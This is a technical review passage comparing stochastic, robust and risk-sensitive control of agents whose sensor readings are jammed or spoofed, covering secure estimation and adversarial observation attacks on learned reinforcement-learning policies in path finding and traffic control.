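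A limit on the average share of losses is not enough to keep the error small in a system with continuing noise. Cetinkaya and colleagues point out that their limit permits any number of losses in a row if the attacker first waits long enough. For example, a jammer with a long-run share of one third can leave 40 exchanges alone and then block 20 in a row. In the model, which has no noise, the 40 successes shrink the squared state by a factor of 16⁴⁰, which far outweighs the later growth of 4²⁰. In a real system, noise keeps the state from shrinking below some floor, so the quiet period doesn't offset the later growth, and the 20 losses multiply the squared error by about a trillion. A designer who needs a limit on the error also needs a limit on consecutive losses, which some earlier models impose.

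The two notions of stability give different limits even for random losses. In the example with factors of 4 and 16, the mean square stays finite only if fewer than 24% of exchanges fail, compared with 67% for almost-sure stability. Between those rates, practically every run settles to zero, but rare long streaks of losses make the mean square grow without bound. Cetinkaya and colleagues use the weaker notion, almost-sure stability, because calculating an expected value requires the probabilities of attacks, which a defender doesn't know. For the same reason, a designer can't use the critical rate from Sinopoli and colleagues as a safe limit on jamming.

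### Choosing the direction

An attacker who can falsify readings also chooses the direction of the error, and this advantage grows with the number of values in a reading. Let x be a reading with d numbers, and suppose that the agent's response (how far it turns the wheel, say) is the weighted sum w·x. An error r changes the response by w·r. The worst error of length ε points along w and changes the response by ε‖w‖. An error of the same length in a random direction changes it by ε‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and w. All directions are equally likely, so the error's squared length is spread evenly over the d dimensions on average, and cos²θ averages 1/d. The typical effect of a random error is therefore 1/√d of the worst one.

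For a position with three coordinates, the attacker's advantage is a factor of only 1.7. Policies that play Atari video games commonly take four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, which is 28,224 numbers, and the factor rises to 168. Random testing would not reveal the danger, because in that many dimensions the probability that a random error has even a tenth of the worst effect is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

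Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a matching result for linear classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category. If the smallest error that changes the category of a d-dimensional input has length r, a random error needs a length of around √d · r. An attacker who can alter only m randomly selected dimensions needs an error of about √(d/m) · r. With control over 1% of the dimensions, that is about 10r, so an attacker who controls a small part of a camera image is already far more dangerous than noise.

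The exact factor depends on how often random noise must change the result before it counts as harmful. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, where √d is 50, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case error. The example uses a strict standard, counting noise as harmful once it changes the category 1% of the time.

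A similar square root appears when errors add up over time. Suppose a vehicle calculates its position from a speed reading every second, and each reading is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, randomly too high or too low. After 100 seconds, the position is off by about 1 metre. If an attacker makes every reading too high by the same amount, it is off by 10 metres.

The argument about directions assumes a linear response, and a neural network's response is not linear. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved boundaries between categories, but only if the curvature is small. A random error has to be about √d · r long to reach a flat boundary at distance r. Over that length, a boundary with curvature κ bends by roughly κdr²/2, so the flat estimate is good only if this bend is small compared with r. For the stack of images, the theorem requires a radius of curvature of at least 140,000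 times r. If the boundary curves more sharply, random noise may do much more or much less harm than the √d rule predicts.

Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for several deep networks, which suggests the boundaries were nearly flat close to the data. But they tested image classifiers. Unlike a classifier, a policy affects its next input through its actions, so it may correct an early error or make it worse. The factor also depends on how the threat model measures errors. If the attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount, its advantage over random changes of the same size is √d when all the pixels matter equally, and disappears when only one pixel matters.

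### Choosing which readings get through

Information about the system lets a jammer do more harm with the same number of jams. Cetinkaya and colleagues show this in the example that is stable if fewer than two thirds of exchanges fail. About 40% of exchanges fail at random, and a jammer may block one in three. If it blocks every third exchange, 40% of its jams hit exchanges that would have failed anyway. The total failure rate is then 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60%, and the system stays stable. If the jammer can tell which exchanges have already failed and jams only the others, the total rises to about 73%, and in their simulations the state grew without limit. A jammer without this information would have to block 56% of exchanges to reach the same total.

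A jammer that also watches the state has more control over the outcome. In another simulation, such a jammer attacked only while the state was below a chosen level, and this held the state near that level. A stronger controller can counter the jammer that skips failed exchanges. If the controller shrinks the state to a tenth instead of a quarter, the system tolerates a failure rate of almost 77% and is stable again.

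If readings are noisy, a jammer can also make the agent believe something false. Suppose the truck at the two junctions has a camera that identifies the junction correctly 80% of the time. Under the truck's model, each report multiplies the odds in favour of the reported junction by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A jammer who sees each report before it arrives blocks the correct ones and lets the wrong ones through. After about 15 reports, three wrong ones have arrived, and the truck's odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, in favour of the wrong junction. The truck ignores the 12 blanks because it takes them for accidents.

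If 12 of the 15 reports had gone missing by chance, each of the other three would still have been right 80% of the time. Three reports that agree would then be wrong once in 65 cases, the rate the truck's belief implies, but under the attack they are wrong every time.

Jamming can therefore mislead an agent much as spoofing does, even though every report that arrives is genuine. Under jamming, the true junction always stays in the set of possible states, but here it has a probability of only 1.5%, which is little protection for a truck that turns as soon as it is 95% sure.

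A weaker jammer can still make the camera worthless by blocking three quarters of the correct reports, which is 60% of all reports. Right and wrong reports then arrive equally often. A random loss of 60% would only make the truck wait two and a half times as long for the same evidence. If the jammer blocks more than three quarters of the correct reports, each additional report tends to push the belief further towards the wrong junction, so waiting makes things worse.

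This attack requires the jammer to know what each report says. Cetinkaya and colleagues mention encryption as a way to keep an attacker from learning how the system behaves. If the jammer can't read the truck's reports or predict the camera's mistakes, the reports that get through are right 80% of the time, even if the jammer knows exactly where the truck is. The jammer can still choose where to leave the truck without a report, as in the earlier example of the missing satellite fix.

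### Calculating how much error a policy can tolerate

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, compute the largest deviation δ from the observation model that keeps a given policy's loss within what the designer will accept. Each probability in the observation function O may change by up to δ, except that observations with probability zero remain impossible. The policy must be a finite-state controller, which is a flowchart with a limited number of memory states.

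The method's inner layer finds the worst observation model for a given δ and the policy's value under that model. A larger δ allows every model that a smaller one does, so this worst value never rises as δ grows. The outer layer can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Kraske and colleagues compare two kinds of deviation. A fixed deviation can depend on the state and the action but doesn't change over time, as with a badly calibrated sensor. A history-dependent deviation can also vary with what the agent has already seen and done, which is closer to an attacker who watches the agent and adapts. The second kind includes the first, so a policy can never tolerate larger history-dependent deviations than fixed ones.

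Their rover example shows how the two can differ. The rover must decide whether to drive through a sandy corridor, which it can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures size first, then texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it has correctly measured "large", it would enter after a false reading of "smooth". If it has wrongly measured "small", it would enter after a true reading of "angular". A fixed deviation must use the same texture error rate in both cases, but a history-dependent one can raise it in the first and lower it in the second.

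With δ = 0.1, the policy's worst value is 0.8521 for fixed deviations and 0.8466 for history-dependent ones. If the designer accepts a 10% loss, the tolerated δ is 0.1078 for fixed deviations and 0.1006 for history-dependent ones.

Tolerance differs far more between problems than between the two kinds of deviation. The results below are for history-dependent deviations. In RockSample, a robot on a grid uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting.

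| Problem | Accepted loss of value | Tolerated δ |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5% | 0.0031 |
| Tiger | 85% | 0.0469 |
| Rover, full navigation problem | 20% | 0.2 |
| RockSample, 5 by 5 grid | 25% | 0.7063 |

In the tiger problem, lowering the accuracy of the agent's hearing by less than five percentage points can reduce the policy's value by 85%, while in RockSample no change to the sensor can reduce it by more than 35%. The loss is also limited, though less tightly, in a cancer-screening example, where even an arbitrarily bad test could take away only about 48 of the policy's 98.5 quality-adjusted life years.

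Policies with similar expected performance can also differ in how much extra sensor error they tolerate. In a factory example, Kraske and colleagues compare a policy for an inspection machine that is 99% accurate with one for a machine that is 90.2% accurate. Each policy lets through about one bad part in 100 if its machine works as expected, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error.

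The history-dependent calculation is also easier, because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It handled a model with 1.5 million states in about half an hour, while the calculation for fixed deviations ran out of memory on a version of the tiger problem with 14 states.

The rover example doesn't measure how much an attacker's choices add to the harm from chance, so its small gap doesn't show that they add little. A fixed deviation is already the worst one available, and it can depend on the true state. Neither calculation includes an error that is random in direction or independent of the true state.

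The limit δ also applies to each step separately, so it excludes an attacker who saves up failures for the decisive step. In the drone's 100-step mission, δ = 0.01 lets the attacker raise the probability of failure at that step only from 1% to 2%. The limit would have to be 0.99 to include an attacker who is certain to block that step, even one who blocks nothing else. A policy that tolerates δ = 0.1 may therefore have no protection against a jammer who blocks one reading in 100. A designer could cover that jammer by adding its number of remaining jams to the state and then solving for the worst jamming schedule against the policy.

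## What does worst-case control theory predict for a design that assumes random noise?

Control engineers have two standard ways to design a system that acts on imperfect readings. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes random noise and minimises the average loss. H-infinity control makes no assumption about probabilities and limits the loss from the worst disturbance of a given size. The equations of the two methods differ by one term, so engineers can calculate how much a design loses by assuming random noise when it faces an attacker.

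### Two designs for one system

Both methods start from the same linear model:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ
yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ

Here x is the hidden state (such as position and speed), u is the control and y is the reading. The term w is a disturbance to the state, such as a gust of wind, and v is the sensor error, through which a spoofer acts. The designer chooses a penalty for each step, written |z|², which is usually a weighted sum of the squares of the state and the control.

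LQG control treats w and v as normally distributed noise, independent from one step to the next, and minimises the expected total of |z|². The solution has two parts, a Kalman filter that estimates the state and a controller that acts as if the estimate were the true state. Engineers can design the two parts separately, which Xiao, Yang and Menq (2026), in *H2/H∞ Control for Stochastic Differential Systems with Partial Observation*, call the separation principle. Lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, attribute the method's popularity to its convenient formulas and reasonable computing effort, and mention its use in the space programme and in aircraft design.

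H-infinity control looks for a controller that, starting from rest, satisfies this bound for every possible w and v:

Σ|z|² ≤ γ²(Σ|w|² + Σ|v|²)

Engineers call these sums of squares "energy", so γ² limits the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy, and a smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

The bound describes a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks w and v to maximise Σ|z|² − γ²(Σ|w|² + Σ|v|²), where γ² is the penalty for each unit of disturbance energy. The opponent can always get zero by setting both w and v to zero, and the bound holds exactly when the opponent can't get more.

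A one-dimensional state that the controller can see is enough to show where this price enters. Let xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, with a cost of Qx² + Ru² per step, and suppose that the rest of the game is worth Sx² to the opponent from state x. At each step the opponent chooses w to maximise S(ax + bu + w)² − γ²w². If S exceeds γ², a larger disturbance always more than pays for itself, and the opponent's gain has no limit. If S is below γ², the opponent has a best w. Choosing u to do as well as possible against it gives the Riccati equation:

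S = Q + a² / (1/S + b²/R − 1/γ²)

As γ grows, the term 1/γ² vanishes and the equation becomes the one for LQG's controller.

With a, b, Q and R all equal to 1, the LQG solution is S = 1.618, with the control u = −0.618x. Lowering γ raises S and strengthens the control until, at γ² = 2, S reaches 2 and the condition S < γ² fails. At that limit the controller cancels the whole state at every step. Each disturbance w then adds a penalty of w² through the state and another w² through the control that removes it. The ratio of total penalty to w² is therefore 2, and no controller can guarantee a lower ratio.

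If the controller receives only noisy readings, an H-infinity design needs a second Riccati equation, for the estimate, and a condition that links the two equations.

### A stochastic design with almost no margin

A controller with access to the whole state that minimises expected cost also tolerates large errors in its gain, the strength of its control response. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's slides, the loop stays stable if the gain falls to half the intended value or rises without limit. According to the abstract of Doyle's (1978) *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, there are no such guarantees when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

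In Doyle's example, x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂, and x₂ changes at the rate x₂ + u, so the system runs away without control. The sensor measures x₁. Let q be the weight that the design puts on deviations of the state, and σ the strength of the noise acting on the state, relative to the sensor noise. The controller's gains are then f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter's are d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the true loop gain is m times what the designer assumed, stability requires

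1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The loop therefore goes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). Both f and d are always more than 4, so a 6.25% rise in m destabilizes the loop whatever weights the designer picks. With q and σ at 10,000, a 0.01% rise is enough.

In a loop with one sensor and one control, multiplying every reading by m has the same effect on stability as multiplying the control by m. A spoofer who makes every reading 7% too large therefore destabilises every version of this design. The false readings are almost right near the target, because 7% of a small deviation is tiny, and the error grows only as the system moves away from the target.

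A constant offset also does damage, since adding 1 to every reading moves the true position by df, which is more than 16. Offsets and scale errors exploit the same weakness. If the position responds to a sensor error with 16 times its size, then an error equal to one sixteenth of the position produces enough movement to sustain itself. An H-infinity design that counts sensor error as a disturbance and position as an output bounds the energy gain from one to the other by γ, and the loop stays stable under any scale error smaller than 1/γ.

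Doyle proved that a stochastic design can be fragile, but not how often this happens. Doyle's example is an unstable system, though the note says that stable ones with equally small margins are easy to construct. Doyle recommends testing the margins of each design, and perhaps adding fictitious noise to the filter's model. With q and σ both equal to 1, the loop in the example tolerates a rise in gain of only 5.6%. Suppose the engineer instead gives the filter a deliberately wrong model, in which noise a million times as strong as the sensor noise enters at the same point as the control. The loop then tolerates a sixfold rise, and a constant offset of 1 moves the position by 0.2 instead of 18.

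### Why a robust filter may rely more on the sensor

One might expect a filter built for the worst case to be wary of its sensor. A small example shows the opposite. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line, its position changes each second by a random amount with variance 1, and a sensor reports the position with an error of variance 1. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction K of the gap between the new reading and the old estimate. In the long run, K comes from these equations:

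P = 1 + 1 / (1/P + 1 − 1/γ²)
K = P / (P + 1)

When γ is infinite, the H-infinity filter becomes the Kalman filter, and P is the variance of the estimate just before a reading arrives. Inside the fraction, 1/P is the information already in the estimate and 1 is the information in the new reading. For finite γ, the filter also subtracts 1/γ², as if a second sensor supplied negative information. *Linear estimation in Krein spaces. Part II. Applications* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1996) develops this resemblance into a general theory that covers H-infinity filtering, quadratic games and risk-sensitive control as special cases. With negative information, a solution may not exist, and here one exists only if γ is above 1.

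| Filter | Gain K | Worst ratio of error energy to disturbance energy | Mean squared error under random noise | Error energy from one reading that is off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 0.618 | 1.38 | 0.618 | 0.45 |
| H-infinity, γ² = 2 | 0.667 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| H-infinity, γ close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

The H-infinity filter gives the sensor more weight because the opponent in its game can push the vehicle as well as falsify the reading. If something pushes the vehicle by 1 in the same direction every second, the estimate lags behind by (1 − K)/K. This lag is 0.62 for the Kalman filter, 0.5 for the filter with γ² = 2, and zero for a filter that sets its estimate equal to each reading. However, a constant sensor offset of 1 shifts the estimate by 1 for every K above zero. The worst ratio improves only because the filter follows pushes more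 quickly, and the last column shows that this leaves it more exposed to a single false reading.

No filter can get the worst ratio below 1. An attacker can let the vehicle drift very slowly, using almost no energy, and falsify the readings so that they stay at zero. The attacker could produce the same readings with the vehicle drifting the other way, so no estimate can be right in both cases, and in at least one of them the error energy is at least as large as the energy of the falsification. Of the Kalman filter's 1.38, then, 1 is unavoidable and 0.38 is due to assuming random noise. Against a constant offset alone, that assumption adds nothing to the ratio, because with one sensor no filter can distinguish a shifted sensor from a shifted vehicle.

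The designer can instead weight the sensor channel differently. Setting the sensor error variance to 100 in the model lowers the Kalman gain to 0.095, and a single false reading then adds only a ninth as much error energy as before. But a constant offset still shifts the estimate by its full amount, only more slowly, and the estimate now lags the state by 9.5 under a steady push of 1. An H-infinity design with the same weights can't guarantee a γ² below 100, because the weights scale an offset of 10 to a disturbance of size 1.

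Some published robust designs don't let the opponent control the sensor. In Xiao and colleagues' model, illustrated with a drone in gusty wind, the worst-case disturbance acts only on the state. The sensor readings contain random noise and a bias, but the filter is given the bias and subtracts it. The opponent is also weaker than the attacker in a one-sided game, because its disturbance may depend only on what the controller has observed.

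*Risk-Sensitive Extended Kalman Filter* (Jordana, Meduri and colleagues, 2023) lets the opponent disturb both the state and the measurements. In one simulation, a drone carries a load of unknown mass and drops it halfway. The mean squared tracking error was 0.0011 with this filter and 0.0024 with an ordinary extended Kalman filter, which is a Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. The drone's mass changed unexpectedly in that test, but no sensor was attacked, so the result is evidence about disturbances to the state and only weak evidence about spoofing. Worst-case design helps against a spoofer only if the designer has included the attacked sensor in the model and given its errors a suitable weight.

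### An adversary who pays for improbable noise

So far the two theories look like rivals, one with probabilities and one without. Risk-sensitive control connects them. It keeps the noise model but minimises the expected exponential of the total cost C, which penalises very bad outcomes more heavily than the plain average does. A standard identity shows what this amounts to:

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θC)] = max_Q { E_Q[C] − (1/θ) D(Q‖P) }

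P is the noise model and θ is the degree of risk aversion. On the right, an adversary replaces P with any other distribution Q and incurs a penalty of 1/θ times the relative entropy D(Q‖P), which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. The adversary's best choice multiplies each outcome's probability under P by exp(θC) and rescales, so high-cost outcomes become more likely.

The drone in the earlier example has a 1% chance of missing the one reading it needs to land. If a crash has a cost of 10, the expected cost is 0.1. With θ = 0.1, the drone plans as though the chance of missing the reading were 2.7%. That chance rises to 60% with θ = 0.5 and 99.6% with θ = 1. The drone still uses a random-failure model, but when it is sufficiently risk-averse, its plan is nearly the same as one that assumes an attacker.

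The adversary can't use an outcome that has probability zero under P, because the relative entropy would be infinite. Kargin, Malik and colleagues call this a significant drawback of measuring departures by relative entropy in *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon* (2024). If the agent at the two doors assumes that its sensor never points to the wrong door, no amount of risk aversion prepares it for a false reading.

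Risk aversion doesn't stop that agent from waiting forever either if it cares only about reaching the goal, because waiting still looks certain to succeed for every θ. Risk aversion can stop the waiting if each blank also adds 1 to the agent's loss. The model gives a blank a probability of one in ten, so the adversary's penalty for jamming a query with certainty is (1/θ) ln 10, or about 2.3/θ. Once θ is above 2.3, this penalty is smaller than the loss each jam adds. The risk-sensitive loss from waiting until a reading arrives is then infinite, so the agent prefers to guess.

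### From a belief to an information state

In *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, James, Baras and Elliott (1994) worked out how risk-sensitive control turns into each of the other two theories. Their model has a hidden state, with noise of variance ε in both the state and the readings. They set θ to μ/ε, where μ is a fixed measure of risk aversion.

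In the small-risk limit, where μ goes to zero while the noise stays the same, the problem becomes ordinary stochastic control with an expected cost.

In the small-noise limit, where ε goes to zero while μ stays fixed, the problem becomes a deterministic game. The identity above explains why. To shift normal noise of variance ε by an amount w, the adversary needs a relative entropy of w²/(2ε). Each unit of relative entropy carries a penalty of 1/θ = ε/μ, so the total penalty is w²/(2μ), which does not depend on ε. As ε shrinks, the randomness disappears, but the adversary can still choose any disturbance w with the same penalty as before. This is the H-infinity game with γ² = 1/(2μ).

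The two kinds of agent also need to remember different things. An agent minimizing an expected cost needs only the ordinary belief to make its next decision, but one minimizing an exponential cost must also account for the costs already incurred, because the exponential of a sum is a product and those costs multiply everything that follows. James and colleagues therefore use an information state, which follows the same steps as a belief update but also multiplies each state's weight by the exponential of θ times the cost incurred there. Suppose a vehicle's readings leave it equally likely to be on either of two roads, and it would have incurred 2 more in costs on the first. With θ = 0.5, the information state gives the first road 73% of the total weight.

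In the small-noise limit, the sum over past states becomes a maximum:

pₖ(x′) = maxₓ [ pₖ₋₁(x) + cost of (x, u) − price of the disturbances needed to get from x to x′ and produce the reading ]

For each state the agent might be in, p gives the worst damage from any history that leads there and fits the readings, after subtracting a penalty for the opponent's actions. The agent then chooses its action based on the whole function p, which is hard to compute because p can take infinitely many forms when the state is continuous.

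Engineers prefer to reduce p to a single estimate, as LQG control does with a belief. The usual method picks the state with the largest sum of past damage and future cost, and acts as though the system were there. Jordana and colleagues use this method in their filter. In one dimension, if the ordinary estimate is x̂ with variance P and the future cost is Sx²/2, the filter replaces x̂ with x̂/(1 − μPS). If μPS is 0.2, a drone that estimates it is 4 metres off course acts as though it were 5 metres off. The shift grows without limit as μPS approaches 1, and the game has no solution beyond that point. The requirement that μPS stay below 1 is the one-dimensional form of the condition that links estimation and control.

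James and colleagues identify a condition under which the recipe is exactly optimal and cite a counterexample where it fails. So an engineer can't always make an LQG system robust by keeping its Kalman filter and replacing only the controller, or even by replacing both with separately designed parts.

### Finite states and hidden Markov models

Up to this point the states and readings have been continuous quantities, unlike those in the games with doors and junctions. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, carry the theory over to systems with finitely many states and outputs. This is the closest that control theory comes to partially observable games. The opponent can send the system to a different next state, or replace the output with a false one. The designer gives each disturbance a magnitude, with zero for no disturbance,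 and looks for a controller that guarantees

total cost ≤ β(x₀) + γ × (total magnitude of the disturbances)

where β(x₀) is an allowance for starting in the state x₀. The information state is now a list with one number per state, and the agent updates it with the same maximum as before. Baras and James prove that such a controller exists exactly when a dynamic program that starts from −β returns zero. They also connect the game to hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state and its outputs change at random. If the probability of a disturbance is proportional to exp(−magnitude/ε), then risk-sensitive control of the random model turns into the game as ε goes to zero. A large disturbance in the game therefore corresponds to a very improbable failure in the random model.

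In the two-door example, suppose a jam has magnitude 1, a false reading has magnitude 5, and opening the wrong door brings a loss of 10. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the agent can repeat a query without penalty if it gave a reading. After one reading of "left", the list is 0 for the left door and −5 for the right, because the opponent would have needed a false reading of magnitude 5 if the right door were correct. Opening the left door could still lose 10, a net gain of 5 for the opponent, so the agent queries again. After a second "left", the right door's value is −10, and opening the left door satisfies the bound. The agent has defended itself against spoofing, which the planner that assumes a perfectly truthful sensor could not do.

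For jamming, the result is less welcome, because the naive agent's endless wait is the better policy when judged by the smallest γ. If each blank adds 1 to the agent's loss, waiting for a reading meets the bound with γ = 1, since the loss from the delay never exceeds the number of jams. Guessing after the first blank can lead to a loss of 11 after a single jam, so it needs γ = 11.

An H-infinity guarantee limits harm only in proportion to the size of the attack. A permanent jammer's total attack is unlimited, so the guarantee permits unlimited harm. A one-sided game with no penalty for jamming counts the half of the agent's guesses that succeed. The worst-case bound of Baras and James does not count them, because it has to hold for either door. The guarantee is therefore useful against an attacker with limited power, but nearly worthless against one who can keep jamming without penalty.

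### How many false sensors can an agent correct?

A different branch of control theory limits how many sensors the attacker can reach but not the size of the false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, argue that neither the random noise of stochastic control nor the bounded, natural disturbances of robust control describe an attacker. In their model, a noiseless linear system has p sensors, and the attacker controls an unknown set of at most q of them.

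Suppose an attacker can falsify up to q sensors. An agent can then recover the true state if and only if, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would eventually give different readings. In other words, the system must stay observable (its readings must still determine the state) after the removal of any 2q sensors. If only 2q sensors give different readings in states a and b, they can be split into two groups of q. When the first group's readings match a and the second group's match b, either group could be the false one, and no calculation can determine which, however long the agent watches.

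The agent can see jamming, so to tolerate q jammed sensors the system only has to stay observable after any q sensors are removed. A system with three position sensors can therefore tolerate two jammed sensors but only one spoofed sensor.

The condition limits q to fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi show that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, in the sense that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would. Engineered systems are often exceptions because of their structure. Suppose a vehicle has three position sensors and two speed sensors. The maximum for five sensors is two false ones. But only the three position sensors can tell two positions apart, so the vehicle can correct only one false sensor.

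Feedback can remove this weakness. Suppose an onboard controller has its own secure readings, while a remote supervisor receives the readings of all five sensors over links that an attacker can reach. If the controller makes the vehicle's speed depend on its distance from a target, the speed readings carry information about position. The supervisor can then correct for two false sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi prove that, with a suitable feedback law, a controllable system can allow correction for the maximum number of false sensors and still have almost any response the designer wants.

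Redundant sensors help against an attack only if the design allows for one. If three sensors of equal quality report a position and a spoofer shifts one of them by 300 metres, a Kalman filter averages the readings and its estimate moves towards a point 100 metres away. Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead gives the median, which stays with the two unaffected sensors. The filter's whole loss here comes from not allowing for an attack. With only one or two sensors, no estimator could have recovered the position for certain.

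The general method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. It can correct as many false sensors as any method can, but the computing time may grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi give a faster version that generalises the median, though for some systems it corrects fewer. They also show that if any controller can stabilise the system despite the attack, then the state can be worked out from the readings, so changing the control law can't raise the limit. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) reaches the same limit, just under half the sensors, for an attacker who switches between sensors over time instead of attacking a fixed set.

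### Predictions for a naive agent

These results suggest six predictions about an agent that takes an attacker's work for random noise.

1. An agent that does very well on average can fail when someone distorts its readings slightly but systematically. This is a theorem for LQG control, by Doyle's example, and an analogy for learned policies.
2. A steady error does more harm than random errors of the same size. In the scalar filter this is a theorem: a constant offset of 1 gives a squared error of 1, while random sensor errors of variance 1 contribute only 0.45. For learned policies it is an analogy.
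3. Preparing an agent for disturbances to its movement doesn't protect its sensors, and may leave it more exposed to false readings. This is a theorem for the scalar filter and an analogy for policies trained against pushes or changes in mass.
4. Risk aversion under a random-failure model helps only against failures that the model considers possible. This is a theorem for any probability model, linear or not. The analogy for a network concerns failures that were absent from its training or extremely rare in it.
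5. An agent that plans for the worst case may need to remember more than an ordinary belief. This is a theorem for the risk-sensitive problems and games above, including nonlinear ones. By analogy, memory should help a learned policy that trains against an attacker.
6. An agent can't reliably correct q spoofed sensors unless the remaining sensors would determine the state after the removal of any 2q. The exact condition is a theorem for linear systems without noise. Its negative half is more than an analogy for learned policies, because if two states can produce the same readings under attack, any policy, learned or planned, has to respond to both in the same way.

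## Do learned policies fail as the theory predicts?

Learned policies fail only partly as the theory predicts. They often do badly when someone chooses the errors in their readings, sometimes at error sizes where random errors do no harm. But in some 2026 experiments, random errors did at least as much damage as chosen ones. Much of the damage also comes from a weakness the theory doesn't cover. A neural network can be brittle, meaning that a small change to its input changes its action even though the change hides nothing the agent needs to know.

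Comparing a learned policy with an exact planner that mistakes the attack for random failures helps separate brittleness from a wrong threat model. If the planner would also fail in the same experiment, the wrong model is enough to explain the policy's failure. Otherwise, the problem lies in the network or its training.

### Path finding: an attack that hides nothing

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window around itself as three grids of zeros and ones, marking obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. The attacker knows the neural network that chooses the agents' actions and can change every entry by up to a limit ε. It uses the network's gradient, which shows how each entry affects the choice of action, to push each agent away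 from the action it would otherwise take.

With clean readings, 95.8% of agents reached their goals. The average over 21 kinds and strengths of corruption was 73.3%, and the worst result was 2.5%, which Ahmed attributes to a single gradient step with ε = 0.20. The 2.5% figure needs careful interpretation because a more thorough attack, with ten smaller steps from each of five random starting points, left success at 72.5% with the same limit and at 42.5% with ε = 0.30. It searches for the change that most disturbs each individual action, which may not be the change that most disrupts the team.

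Eleven of the 21 settings use random corruption: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, or the loss of whole layers. But Ahmed didn't match the size of the random corruption to that of the gradient attacks, and the average mixes the two kinds, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from choosing the errors rather than drawing them at random.

The gradient attack also removes no information from the readings. Every true entry is 0 or 1, so with a limit of 0.20 an attacked 1 stays at 0.8 or above and an attacked 0 stays at 0.2 or below. Rounding each entry would recover the true reading exactly, as it would for any limit below 0.5. The game value is therefore as high as the value with clean readings, and the whole loss is avoidable. An exact planner whose model included random errors of this size would also recover the true reading, because only one true reading is consistent with what it observes.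 So these agents fail because their network is brittle, and the gradient attacks can't show what happens when an attacker hides information.

To reduce the brittleness, Ahmed trained a new network with attacks in about 30% of its inputs, computed against a frozen copy of the original network. A penalty discouraged the new network from changing its action when its input changed slightly, and Ahmed kept the version that did best under attack. The worst result rose from 2.5% to 59.2%, with no loss of clean success. Fine-tuning with a further penalty, which favours actions that survive Gaussian noise, raised it to 77.5% and left clean success at 95.0%. Against the thorough attack with ε = 0.30, success rose from 42.5% to 68.3% after the initial training and to 75.8% after fine-tuning.

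All of this only made the agents' actions less sensitive to small changes; it didn't give them a model of an opponent. The reduced sensitivity also has to cover the situations an agent actually encounters. When Ahmed trained a copy to be insensitive using the first policy's recorded journeys, the copy's actions were the most stable of all by a formal measure, but it reached only 57.5% of goals with clean readings because it entered situations that the recordings didn't cover.

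### Traffic signals: random noise that beats the attackers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, compared random errors with errors chosen by an attacker, under the same size limit. They simulated traffic in Jinan and Hangzhou and measured the average travel time. In the random case, each number in the traffic-signal controller's readings changed by a uniformly random amount up to the limit. The other errors came from two attackers that could query the controller but couldn't see inside it. One looked for the change that most altered the choice of signal, and the other for the change that most lowered the controller's estimate of future performance.

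The table shows results in seconds for CoLight, a learned controller, at the lower of two limits. The fixed timetable ignores the sensors.

| Traffic data | Fixed timetable | Uniform random noise | Attack on the action | Attack on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 483 | 455 | 493 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 749 | 564 | 344 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 482 | 447 | 376 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 971 | 752 | 507 |
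| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 568 | 497 | 442 |

Uniform noise did more harm than either attacker in four of these five cases, and in 18 of 20 when the higher limit and a second learned controller, MPLight, are included. The worst possible attack would do at least as much harm as noise, because the attackers were allowed to make any change that the noise could make.

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how an attack can miss the worst case. In one example, an agent on a grid reaches a junction where the routes to the reward and to disaster both go right, so an attack that always changes the agent's action there steers it away from disaster. Their own attack first learns the worst course of action for the agent, then falsifies readings to lead the agent along it. Their attack produced the lowest rewards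 in the vast majority of the environments they tried. A policy's score under a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on its value under the worst attack, which may be much lower.

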